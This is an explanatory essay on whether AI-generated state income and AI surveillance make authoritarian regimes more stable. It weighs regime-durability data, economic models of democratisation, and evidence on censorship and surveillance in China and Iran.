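# Do AI wealth and AI monitoring make authoritarian regimes more stable?

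## What regime stability means and how autocrats keep power

Most governments depend on their own people for money and information. Taxes on wages, purchases and profits pay for police and schools, and officials learn about shortages, corruption or unrest largely because people tell them. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could reduce both kinds of dependence. If AI systems came to produce most of a country's output with little human labour, a government could live on that income much as some states live on oil. Political scientists use the term "rent" for income that reaches the state without any tax on its citizens' work. AI production on that scale is still a projection, but software that reads messages, follows phones and recognises faces already exists, and it can give the police a good deal of information that no citizen chose to share.

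Would an autocracy with both AI income and AI monitoring last longer than it otherwise would, and longer than a democracy, or would it become more fragile? The question concerns much of the world. V-Dem, a research project that scores countries on how democratic they are, counts 92 autocracies in its 2026 report and finds democracy back at levels last seen in 1978 (Fortune, 2026).

An autocracy, or authoritarian regime, is a state whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. The term covers ruling monarchies, juntas and one-party states, as well as states whose elected presidents have since rigged the rules. Regime stability, or durability, means a low yearly chance that the whole system of rule will be replaced by a different one. A stable regime can be poor, brutal and widely hated.

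### Protest, the fall of a leader and the fall of a regime

Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* defines a regime as the formal and informal rules that determine which interests are represented in the leadership group and whether those interests can restrain the ruler. The paper counts a regime as ended when an opponent wins a competitive election and takes office, when a coup, uprising, rebellion or invasion puts a different sort of group in charge, or when the rulers change the rules so that other people can hold power.

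A regime often survives its leader's fall. When Islamic extremists assassinated Egypt's president Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak, an officer from the same inner circle, took over and the regime carried on. In Iran, protests brought down the shah in 1979, and a new autocracy under Muslim clerics followed. After weeks of similar protests, Zine Ben Ali fled Tunisia in January 2011, and the elites who had supported him moved the country toward democracy. Geddes and colleagues find that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War brought a change of regime, and fewer than a quarter brought democracy.

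A study's findings can therefore depend on how it measures stability. The average autocratic leader lasts about seven years, half as long as the average regime, so measuring survival by leaders makes autocracies look far less stable than they are. Counting the years until a country democratises overstates stability, because one unbroken stretch of autocracy may contain several regimes. The political scientist Adam Przeworski and his co-authors used such stretches and concluded that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues object that the evidence shows only that crises do not make democracy more likely, since a crisis may still replace one dictatorship with another. Claims that oil money or surveillance "keeps autocracy in place" can likewise confuse the survival of a particular regime with the absence of democracy.

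Protest is even less closely tied to regime breakdown. Frantz and Wright report in *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* that 60% of dictatorships faced at least one anti-government protest of 50 people or more between 2000 and 2017. Over the same years, 44 authoritarian regimes fell. Protests unseated ten of them, 19 lost power through elections, and the other 15 fell in other ways. Most protests therefore did not bring down a regime, and preventing every protest would have closed off the route by which just under a quarter of these regimes fell.

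### Repression, co-optation and responsiveness

Ordinary citizens, organised opponents and members of the ruling elite can all threaten an autocrat. In *The three pillars of stability*, Gerschewski (2013) argues that rulers hold off these threats with repression, co-optation and legitimation. He defines legitimation as any process that wins people's belief in the regime's right to rule, or at least their tolerance of it.

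Repression subdues opposition by force or by making it risky. Modern autocracies mostly prefer targeted repression, the scholarly term for repressing chosen individuals rather than whole groups, because mass violence invites foreign sanctions, damages the economy and can split the elite or drive more people into the streets. Chinese authorities, for example, anticipate events that protesters might rally around and act against dissidents beforehand. Xu cites this practice in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* as typical of everyday control in a settled dictatorship.

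Co-optation gives people benefits so that they do not oppose the regime. The classic method is a ruling party that reserves good jobs for its members. Majalla's *Paths to Power*, a review of a book by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, remarks that such patronage fills the party with opportunists. Yet autocracies that rule through a dominant party last about twice as long as those that do not, so opportunists with something to lose apparently still help keep a regime in power. A regime can also provide benefits to everyone, such as clean water or a growing economy. This avoids a weakness of private deals with known opponents, in which either side can cheat. The ruler can stop paying once the danger has passed, and the opponent can take the money and organise anyway.

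Cash aid to the poor falls between these forms. China's Minimum Livelihood Guarantee, known as dibao, tops up the income of households below a line set by each locality. The state can use the payments to discourage unrest, and because officials decide household by household who qualifies, it also has a reason to look closely at the people it pays.

Authoritarian responsiveness means that officials act on citizens' requests although no election forces them to. For example, a resident of a Chinese city writes to the mayor's online mailbox about a broken heating system, and the city repairs it. Gerschewski does not list responsiveness as a separate pillar. It fits best as a way of earning what he calls performance legitimacy, which is support based on results rather than ideology. He thinks autocracies depend on such results more than scholars usually assume. Mexico's PRI, which ruled for decades,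 drew real public support from years of growth and lost the presidency in 2000 once younger voters had no memory of that growth. Citizens' complaints also give the government information.

### The ruler's information problem

That second use matters because autocrats find honest information hard to get. People who fear punishment hide what they think, so the ruler does not know who opposes the regime or how strongly. Democratic leaders can learn this from a critical press and real elections. The same fear also protects the ruler, because it leaves dissenters unsure how many others there are, which keeps them from acting together.

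Autocrats have many partial ways to learn about their citizens and officials. *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, by Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues, describes elections with a foregone result as "opinion barometers", and local contests reveal which party officials are competent. An older method is to use large numbers of police and informants. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had almost 100,000 regular employees by 1989 and, by some accounts, between 500,000 and two million informants in a population of about 16 million, according to CNAS's *The Digital Dictators* (2020). That is about one employee for every 160 people and one informant for every 8 to 32. Few states could afford this. Software does some of the same work with far fewer staff, which is why Xu expects rulers with good digital surveillance to arrest more known opponents and spend less on pleasing everybody else.

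East Germany's collapse suggests that information alone does not keep a regime in power, because the Stasi was at its most elaborate when the regime fell. Gerschewski attributes the collapse to disenchantment. From the 1970s, citizens increasingly judged the state by what it delivered, and it delivered too little. The Stasi's detailed files on disappointed citizens did not improve the supply of goods. Much of the disagreement over AI and autocracy is about whether a state with abundant AI income would avoid this, since it could pay for what surveillance showed people wanted.

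### How long regimes last

The main source on how long autocracies last is a dataset by Geddes, Wright and Frantz. It covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million inhabitants, and records when each began and ended. The dataset sorts regimes by who controls policy, appointments and the security services. In a dominant-party regime, a party has control, as in Mexico under the PRI. These are often called one-party regimes, though other parties may legally exist. In a military regime, a group of officers has control and can restrain its leader. In a personalist regime, control belongs to a single ruler whom neither party nor army can restrain. Idi Amin of Uganda counts as personalist even though he was a general. Monarchies are a separate category.

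About 2% of monarchies fail in a given year, compared with about 13% of military regimes. Regimes of all kinds last a median of 14 years, while military and personalist regimes last a median of eight. The 2% figure for monarchies rests on few cases, since only 12 fell during the period and seven survived it.

Military regimes last the shortest time of any type of autocracy, although they control the armed forces. Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) attribute this in *Military Rule* to officers' priorities. Most officers value the unity of the army, and when quarrels over policy threaten to split it, they often negotiate a return to the barracks. Military rulers who later create a civilian party last on average three times as long as those who have none. Personalist regimes tend to fall with their ruler. The Duvaliers in Haiti passed power from father to son, but such handovers are rarer under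 personalist rule than in other autocracies.

A yearly risk of breakdown is easier to grasp as a lifespan. If a regime has the same chance *p* of breaking down every year, its chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t* and its expected lifespan is 1/*p* years, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. A 2% yearly risk therefore means an expected lifespan of about 50 years, and a 1% risk about 100.

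| Yearly risk of breakdown | Expected lifespan | Half have fallen after | Still standing after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 69 years | 78% |
| 2% (monarchies) | 50 years | 34 years | 60% |
| 5% (all autocracies, roughly) | 20 years | 14 years | 28% |
| 13% (military regimes) | 8 years | 5 years | 3% |

The 5% row follows from the dataset's totals. Of the 280 regimes, 54 were still in power in 2010, so 226 had ended over 4,587 years of autocratic rule, or just under 5% a year. At that rate, half of all regimes would end within about 14 years, which matches the median that Geddes and colleagues report. A constant risk is a simplification, since the danger rises in a slump or when an old ruler dies, but it is not far off when averaged over many regimes.

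Small changes in yearly risk therefore matter a great deal to a ruler but are very hard to detect from outside. If AI cut the yearly risk of breakdown from 2% to 1% in 54 autocracies, one would expect about five breakdowns over a decade instead of ten. A war or a recession could easily change the count by as much.

Some see the longer survival of dictatorships as an early sign that digital tools help autocrats keep power. According to Democracy Digest's summary of work by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, the typical dictatorship ruled for around ten years between 1946 and 2000 and for nearly 25 since. Digital tools began to spread around 2000, but the timing is only suggestive because the mix of regimes was also changing. Military regimes, which fail most often, had been growing scarcer since the 1980s, which would lengthen the average even without new technology. Dominant-party regimes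 also declined by about half at the end of the Cold War, which should have shortened it. Without a comparison within each regime type, nobody can say how much of the increase is due to digital tools.

### What studies inside China can observe

Much of the best evidence on welfare, surveillance and official responsiveness comes from China, where researchers can compare hundreds of counties or cities under one government. These comparisons are good at isolating a policy's effect, but they cannot show whether it helps the regime survive, because all the counties share one regime and it has not fallen. Researchers instead use proxies such as protests, arrests, security budgets, spending on public goods and public opinion. Xu, for instance, measures arrests of activists and county spending.

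Protests, arrests and opinion polls are only indirect measures of regime stability. Fewer protests may reflect contentment or fear, and more arrests may reflect better police information or more opposition. Opinion polls are the least reliable of the three because people who suspect surveillance censor their answers, as The Loop's *Why autocrats’ strategies of legitimation are worth studying* points out. Pollsters therefore have the same difficulty as rulers in learning what people think.

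The Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949, but its long survival is by itself weak evidence of how likely it is to lose power in a given year. A regime with a 2% yearly risk of falling has about a 21% chance of lasting those 77 years, and one with a 1% risk has about a 46% chance, so the record is consistent with either figure.

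## The case that AI makes autocracies more durable

Several writers expect AI to make autocracies harder to bring down. They include two essayists worried about mass unemployment, a group of AI safety researchers and the chief executive of an AI company. Together, their arguments rest on five premises. None defends all five in full, but *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a paper for a conference on safe and ethical AI, comes closest. The premises about soldiers and monitoring matter most, because a ruler who no longer needs citizens' money can still be overthrown by a mutiny or mass protests.

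### Premise 1: AI income reaches the state without citizens' labour

Drago and Laine (2025) make the fullest version of this case in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays. The name plays on the "resource curse", economists' term for the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and stay poorer than countries with varied economies. In their account, a government that wants more revenue today has to make its people more productive. It builds schools and roads, keeps the courts working and tolerates some free speech, and the people whose work pays for all this can bargain for more. If AI did most of the work, revenue would come from taxing the companies that own or use it. Schools would no longer pay for themselves in future taxes, and the government would lose little by ignoring the people who would have attended them.

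Drago and Laine expect AI income to reduce a government's reliance on its people more than oil income does. Oil runs out, so Saudi Arabia has a reason to build up other industries, and an oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries. AI income doesn't run out in this way, and AI could also do the work of soldiers and officials.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion about states in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues more broadly that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without an AI takeover. They point out that South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers to grow, and that both were democracies two generations later. On their view, educating those workers helped to end the two autocratic regimes. An autocracy with AI income could avoid that change because it could grow without educating its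 people.

Drago and Laine write that the curse is taking hold once other governments' revenue starts to look like that of Norway, which gets about 30% from oil, or Saudi Arabia, which gets 75%. By comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, so a rising share of revenue from AI would be a sign of the curse only if rulers' behaviour also changed, for example if they cut schools and ignored taxpayers. The money also has to reach the ruler. An autocracy that hires its AI from American or Chinese companies would be paying those companies instead of collecting the income itself. Whether windfalls keep autocrats in power is a separate question, which studies of oil states test directly.

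### Premise 2: AI replaces the workers and soldiers whose refusal could bring a regime down

Every autocracy so far has needed people to do its policing. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limits governments in two ways. A government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers come from, because the army may overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Both limits weaken as machines take over the work.

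Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives this premise the most prominence. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that today's autocracies are restrained by their need for people to carry out orders, because there are limits to how inhumane people are willing to be. He argues that swarms of armed drones would have no such limits and could follow every citizen around. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warns that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to object to. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, adds that China has already invested in police robots that could attack dissidents.

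Workers lose leverage over the government in a similar way. A general strike threatens a government because it stops trains and closes power stations. If AI runs both, a strike mostly hurts the strikers. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that owners of capital have always needed labour, and that once they no longer do, they will have reason to undo reforms such as public education. It presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

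The premise would be proven if a regime's officers refused to fire on a crowd and its machines did it instead, or if a general strike left output and revenue almost untouched. Partial automation is not enough, because an officer who must approve each drone shot can still refuse. In January 2026, Amodei himself described drone warfare as not yet fully autonomous, so the premise is a forecast. Even if it comes true, someone will still control the machines, and that person could stage a coup.

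### Why elites once conceded the vote

The arguments about AI wealth and AI monitoring both draw on a theory of why rulers have shared power. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that elites in nineteenth-century Britain, France, Germany and Sweden widened the vote because they feared revolution, and a promise to share their wealth would not have been enough to prevent one. They did so although they could expect the new voters to tax them. Britain widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and its taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927.

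A slump or a lost war gives the poor a chance to rebel, and the elite promises them money to prevent it. But the elite can stop paying once the danger has passed. The poor foresee this, so they rebel while they can. Giving them the vote solves this problem because it lets them set taxes even in quiet years.

Acemoglu and Robinson turn this into a formal model, which comes down to a comparison of incomes. Let *x* be a poor person's yearly income when the elite shares nothing, and *y* the income when it shares as much as the economy can bear. Let *r* be the yearly income that a revolution would bring, allowing for the destruction it causes. In any year there is a chance *q* that the poor are in a position to revolt, and *β*, a number below 1, is the weight people give to next year's income against this year's. Under democracy the poor get *y* every year. If the elite keeps power and pays only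 when it is frightened, the deal is worth, in yearly terms,

*y* − *β*(1 − *q*)(*y* − *x*).

The term after the minus sign is the money the poor expect to miss out on in quiet years. If *x* is 50, *y* is 65, a chance to revolt comes one year in five and *β* is 0.9, the elite's promise is worth about 54. The elite's best choice then depends on what a revolution would bring.

| Yearly income a revolution would bring the poor | What the elite does |
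|---|---|
| 60 | Extends the vote, because a promise worth 54 will not stop a revolt |
| 52 | Keeps power and pays the poor in years of unrest |
| 45 | Keeps power and pays nothing, because the poor are better off not revolting |

Drones and better policing make a revolution costlier, which lowers *r*. As *r* falls, the elite can first stop offering the vote and then stop offering money. Acemoglu and Robinson's later book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, makes the link to policing explicit. It argues that elites create democracy when repression costs them too much and the poor do not believe their promises. If AI makes repression cheap, the first condition no longer holds.

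In the model, surveillance can also make autocracy less durable if it makes unrest rarer without making it weaker. That lowers *q*, the chance that the poor can threaten a revolt in a given year, and makes the elite's promises less believable. If chances to revolt came one year in twenty, the promise in the example would be worth about 52 instead of 54, and a revolution worth 53 would force the elite to extend the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use the same logic to explain why Germany, with the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state without widening the vote. The threat of revolt was so constant that the poor could trust the payments to continue.

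The other warning is that AI that takes people's jobs lowers *x* as well as *r*, and poorer people have more to gain from a revolution. In the table's last row, the poor stay quiet because a revolution would give them 45, less than the 50 they already have. If their income fell to 30, they would revolt. In this model, to avoid a revolution, either AI has to strengthen the police faster than it impoverishes the public, or the regime has to share its new income.

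Researchers disagree about whether fear of revolt drove democratisation, as Acemoglu and Robinson argue. Aidt, Leon and colleagues find in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution led to pre-emptive reform in nineteenth-century Europe, in Africa and in Britain in 1832. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, since countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 and still needed NATO's air power to remove Muammar al-Qaddafi. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat Acemoglu and Robinson describe, which includes strikes and riots. Von Knebel prefers the explanation that rulers needed mass armies, war taxes and educated workers, and gave votes in exchange. AI would reduce those needs too, so this explanation leads to much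 the same forecast for autocracies. The forecast would change if elites had widened the vote because their values shifted, an explanation Acemoglu and Robinson consider less important.

The theory also covers only some autocracies. It assumes that a rich elite rules over the poor, and *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) excludes socialist dictatorships and some African regimes. It therefore fits a Gulf monarchy better than the Chinese Communist Party. And it explains only transitions to democracy, though many autocracies are replaced by another autocracy.

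### Premise 3: AI monitoring solves the ruler's information problem

The Stasi depended on informants, who could report only what people revealed. Amodei expects powerful AI to overcome this limit. It could break into most computer systems, and read and understand all of a country's electronic communications. He thinks it could then list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so, and police could suppress each small group before it grew. Kulveit and colleagues likewise imagine a state that predicts unrest and stops it before it can put pressure on anyone.

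AI monitoring could help autocracies survive even if AI never made the police better at fighting crowds. Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that dissenters have no trouble acting together, but in a real uprising somebody has to go first. A state that can identify the people likely to go first and visit them at home can prevent a crowd from forming.

A ruler risks relying on a prediction system that seems to work but does not. If police detain everyone the system flags, nobody finds out whether those people would have done anything. A fair test would record the predictions for a group of people, leave them alone for a time and then compare the predictions with what they did, but few security services would want to run it. If these systems work, protest should fall in places that adopt them, even where wages and grievances stay the same. Outsiders can observe protest, and research on facial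 recognition in Chinese localities looks for this effect.

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) see a risk that AI creates a "despotic Leviathan" that watches and controls everyone, and an opposite risk that AI erodes the state's legitimacy until the state can hardly govern.

### Premise 4: AI improves central decisions

Soviet central planners could not process enough information to work out well what a whole economy needed. Von Knebel regards better decision-making as the democratic advantage that automation is most likely to remove. AI can handle far more data than any ministry, and it learns better when all the data is in one place. A government with no regard for privacy can centralize data in this way. Better planning should then bring faster growth and fewer crises, and so more support for regimes that depend on results.

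Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could help a ruler inside the government, because AI systems the ruler can control do not take bribes or build up a following of their own, as provincial governors and ministers can. Amodei describes a "virtual Bismarck", named after the Prussian statesman, an AI adviser on strategy that would help a ruler use drones, surveillance and propaganda most effectively.

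Economic data could eventually show whether AI repairs the weakness of central rule. Von Knebel cites an estimate that countries which become democracies go on to have about 20% higher income per person. If AI repairs this weakness, that gap should narrow, and autocracies that use AI heavily should make fewer expensive mistakes than before. The evidence that democracies innovate more is already mixed. One study of 132 countries over 37 years found that autocracies innovate less, but others found no difference, so some of the gap may never have existed.

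Processing power does not help much if the data is false. A planning system given invented harvest figures will produce a bad plan. The premise that AI helps autocracies govern better therefore depends on the premise about monitoring, and the regime has to watch its own officials as closely as its citizens. The case could most easily do without the premise about better government, since plenty of badly run autocracies have lasted for decades.

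### Premise 5: The regime can afford both generosity and selective force

Amodei thinks powerful AI could bring sustained growth of 10–20% a year. At 10%, an economy doubles in a little over seven years, so a government that spends a fixed share of output on its people would double that spending in the same time. Most citizens would then have something to lose by opposing the government, and the police could concentrate on the few who still did. Von Knebel suggests that autocracies that look after their people, as the Gulf states do, might be the most stable of all, because they would have some of the popular support that has helped democracies. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar state, where crime is lower and services are better but citizens have no influence.

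Drago and Laine disagree, because being able to afford generosity is different from having a reason for it. They borrow a comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014 Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and the same man had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman the number of children dying per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in deep poverty while the president's circle kept the money. (*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, a 2026 paper that wants governments to tax AI use before they stop caring about citizens, puts Oman among the countries where most people live in abject poverty. Its health record says otherwise.)

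Eibl and Hertog attribute the welfare states of Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to credible threats of revolt. This is a serious problem for the five premises taken together. If monitoring and drones remove the threat of revolt, they also remove the reason for Oman's ruler to be generous. Drago and Laine make this argument themselves, and add that a regime that buys people off can always go back to repressing them. They conclude that autocracies with labour-replacing AI will neglect their people.

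A regime that neglects its people might still last, though. The ruler of Equatorial Guinea stayed in power for decades while doing little for most of the population. AI can therefore make autocracies more durable even if their rulers aren't generous, but the argument then depends almost entirely on force, used against people who have little to lose. To support the premise that rulers will be generous, we would need to see a regime that faces no unrest increase its spending on ordinary people while its police detain fewer of them.

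### Durable or permanent?

Writers on this subject easily move from claiming that AI makes autocracies harder to overthrow to claiming that it makes them impossible to overthrow. But von Knebel claims only the first, and Carvalho, who is exploring a worst case, does not predict even that. Drago and Laine warn in *The Intelligence Curse* of a future in which today's power structures become "permanent and frozen", though they also say that incentives make an outcome likely but not certain. Amodei's January essay describes governments that would be extremely difficult to reform or overthrow and a totalitarian state that people cannot escape, and his later essay calls AI repression "potentially permanent". Amodei has a stake in the argument, since he wants the United States to deny China advanced chips and Anthropic supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies. That is a reason to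 check his claims against other work, and people with no such stake do describe the same mechanisms.

Kulveit and colleagues use the strongest language, including "effectively irreversible", but they are describing all humans losing control, dictators included. In their most extreme scenarios, the state stops serving human interests altogether, even the dictator's.

A regime could become much more durable without coming close to lasting a thousand years. Halving the 2% yearly risk of losing power that monarchies have faced would give it an expected century of rule. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need a yearly risk of about 0.07%, roughly a thirtieth of the monarchies' risk, and would have to keep it that low through every succession and war. Amodei writes that if a few blocs each had powerful AI and none could defeat the others, each could go on repressing its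 own population, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. That would make foreign conquest less likely, but it would not settle who takes over when the ruler dies.

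## The case that AI makes autocracies more fragile

Sceptics expect autocracies that rely on AI to misjudge their own people, and so to face more crises they did not see coming. The case for durable autocracy relies heavily on AI monitoring to find discontented people, so that the state can deal with them before they find each other. Sceptics doubt that AI can find them, because it depends on the records citizens leave, and people who live under repression are careful about what they leave. Sceptics also expect the system's mistakes to turn loyal people into opponents, and officials to tamper with its results. Few of them predict that any particular regime will fall.

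### Censorship spoils the training data

A censorship system learns from examples which posts are politically dangerous. As repression increases, people stop writing such posts or write them in coded language, so the system has fewer examples to learn from and performs worse. Eddie Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. The 2023 abstract, reprinted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, calls it the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

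To test this, Yang needed posts by people who were speaking fairly freely. He took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service much like Twitter, from the start of the covid pandemic, when platforms did not yet have to censor certain pandemic topics. He also obtained the model that a Chinese social media company uses to judge which posts are politically sensitive, and treated its judgments as the correct answers. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) writes in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* that he does not know how Yang got the model and assumes Yang has excellent reasons not to say. Yang then simulated users who kept quiet about sensitive matters or pretended to hold safer views, and measured how well AI trained on such data could censor.

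Accuracy fell as the simulated repression rose. It fell most in a simulated crisis, when people stop hiding what they think, because the angry posts that suddenly appear are unlike those the AI was trained on in quiet years. Adding more Weibo posts barely improved accuracy. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which Chinese censors do not control, improved it a good deal, although Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*, a post by Cory Doctorow, reports that the result was still far less accurate than a model trained on uncensored data.

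Censors benefit when people in other countries can speak freely. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) warn that data from democracies helps AI built for repression. A commenter under Farrell's post compared this to an old joke in which the Soviets conquer the world but keep Finland capitalist to find out what things cost. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026) advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly and avoid coded slang, so that the state cannot collect the slang and train on it. Law also thinks posts from abroad are only partly useful to the censors, because people inside China talk about politics differently.

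The experiment could err in either direction. Weibo users had lived with censorship for years before the pandemic, so even the "free" posts were guarded, and the real loss of information may be larger than the simulated one. But the experiment counts AI as accurate when it agrees with a company's model, and Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, found that one commercial Chinese censorship system's decisions differed notably from those of human censors. The experiment also measures only how well AI censors, not how stable the regime is, and a regime can survive many censorship errors.

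Better models might ease this problem. A large language model is trained on an enormous amount of text before anyone uses it to censor, and an operator can describe a newly forbidden subject to it in a sentence instead of collecting thousands of examples. If its training text includes uncensored Chinese writing from abroad, it already has something like Yang's Twitter repair. Xiao Qiang, a Berkeley researcher who examined a leaked Chinese censorship dataset, told TechCrunch that language models would make information control much more efficient and fine-grained. China's own rules limit this somewhat. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) explains that generative AI services there may not train on content the authorities have censored. A security ministry could presumably exempt itself. Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better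 algorithms, more computing power or more data would not be enough.

Both sides may be right, because a regime wants the data both to censor dangerous posts and to learn who is angry and why. Language models should be much better than older systems at recognising posts to delete. But however good the model is, the state can only learn about people's anger this way if they write about it.

The best reply on the second point is that the state can look at what people do instead of what they say. Phones, payment apps, smart meters and cameras record where people go, whom they meet and what they buy, and faking all of these records is much harder than keeping quiet online. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, counts 700 million cameras in China and more mobile phones than people. Someone who leaves their phone at home to attend a meeting creates a gap in the record that may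 look suspicious. Cao and colleagues likewise conclude that the main strength of the system they studied is profiling users on a large scale. However, movement data can show that forty people visited the same flat, but not whether they were planning a strike or celebrating a birthday. It also reveals little about people who have not yet done anything, and these people may be most of the crowd in a sudden uprising.

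Another commenter on Farrell's post objected that the Chinese regime has ruled since 1949 using reports from local officials and informants, and did not need especially good data on public opinion in 1960 or 1989. The objection is fair, because even if AI gives the ruler a poor picture of public opinion, he is no worse informed than Mao Zedong was, unless he has dismissed the informants or trusts the new system more than he trusted them.

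### False alarms and missed opponents

Even with good data, the state has to decide how suspicious a person must look before the police act. A low threshold leads police to act against innocent people, who may come to resent the regime, while a high one lets real opponents go unnoticed. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. Because opponents are rare, false alarms are far more numerous than most people would guess.

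In a hypothetical city of 10 million people, 1,000 are organising against the government. A detector catches 95% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The police receive about 101,000 names, of which 950 belong to organisers and 99,990 to other people, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged is an organiser.

| Share of uninvolved people wrongly flagged | Organisers flagged | Uninvolved people flagged | Organisers as a share of the list |
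|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,999 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 1,000 | 49% |

Anastasopoulos argues in an interview (Selcuk Gultasli, *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*) that people whom the system wrongly labels as threats may become threats as a result. If the police in the invented city detained everybody on the first list, they would make more opponents than they caught if one in 105 of the uninvolved detainees turned against the regime. On the second list, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about one in ten would have to turn. The argument depends on how many people do turn, and Anastasopoulos and Lian give no estimate of that.

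Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they also write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events, since the table shows that a detector with fewer false alarms changes it a great deal. But even with a better detector, the police must choose between more false alarms and more missed organisers. If they reached a false-alarm rate of 0.1% simply by raising the threshold on the old system, they might catch 500 of the 1,000 organisers instead of 950. The paper is more convincing when it argues that accuracy will not stay high, because people who learn which words or journeys attract attention avoid them. It cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

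But a state does not have to detain everyone it flags. It could run a second check using different data, such as phone locations. If the second check were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would cut the list of 101,000 names to about 1,900, nearly half of them organisers. In practice the mistakes would overlap, since a careful organiser hides from both. Human checking would be manageable in this city, although Anastasopoulos and Lian expect it to create a bottleneck. At half an hour a file, 101,000 files would occupy about 25 people for a year, or about 300 if the system produced a new list every month. Language models could also read many of the files.

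Their argument also applies mainly to searches for unknown opponents. They accept that AI works well for confirming a known suspect's identity or location. A regime that mostly watches known activists and former prisoners avoids much of the problem, because opponents are far more common in that group than in the whole population.

A ruler's errors may also do him little harm. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Rory Truex interviewed two leading scholars of Chinese information control, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts. Pan said that Chinese officials tolerate many false positives to avoid missing anyone, and that a backlash comes only when repression disrupts the lives of a large share of the population. Roberts said that more accurate surveillance might provoke less backlash and so strengthen the system. Tony Zirui Yang's research in China, in *Normalization of Censorship* (2025),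 suggests that censoring harmless, everyday content makes censorship seem normal and less serious, so people resist it less. If so, some false alarms help the regime, although having a post deleted is a much smaller harm than being held overnight by the police.

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect regimes to swing between tightening and sudden loosening, which they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is China's zero-covid policy. Health codes on people's phones turned red or green and decided who could travel, and errors sent some people into quarantine. In November 2022, protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, and on 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions. The example shows a backlash against large-scale control, but the lockdowns angered people far more than faulty codes did. The regime survived and detained some of the protesters.

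Iran doesn't fit easily with either the view that surveillance prevents revolt or the view that regimes fall when surveillance fails. The government installed AI cameras to catch women without headscarves, but many women kept defying the rule. In January 2026 millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

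Errors also weaken AI surveillance because much of its power comes from the belief that it sees everything. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where inmates never know whether the guard is watching. People who believe the bluff police themselves at no expense to the state. But they also feign loyalty, which misleads the ruler, and every visible mistake shows them that the system is weaker than they thought. The bluff could fail quickly, because people who see a public mistake can also see that others have noticed it.

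### What local officials pass upward

In the invented city, an official with a career to protect would probably choose the threshold. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that local officials shape their data to suit the central government's latest demand. When leaders call for vigilance, officials inflate threat indicators to look loyal and busy. An official in the city could do this without fabricating data, by lowering the threshold and forwarding 100,000 names instead of 10,000. When leaders call for stability, officials hold back alerts and under-report incidents. Companies that sell surveillance systems add to the distortion by overstating how reliable their products are. The figures that reach the capital look precise, so leaders are likely to trust them more than a governor's letter.

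Chinese local officials were misleading their superiors long before they had AI. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) describes how Wuhan's government kept reporting "no new cases" in early 2020 until important local political meetings were over, although China had built an online disease-reporting system after the 2003 SARS outbreak. Xi Jinping presented his campaign against rural poverty as a triumph of big data and AI, then admitted that some officials had moved villagers into city flats to improve the poverty statistics.

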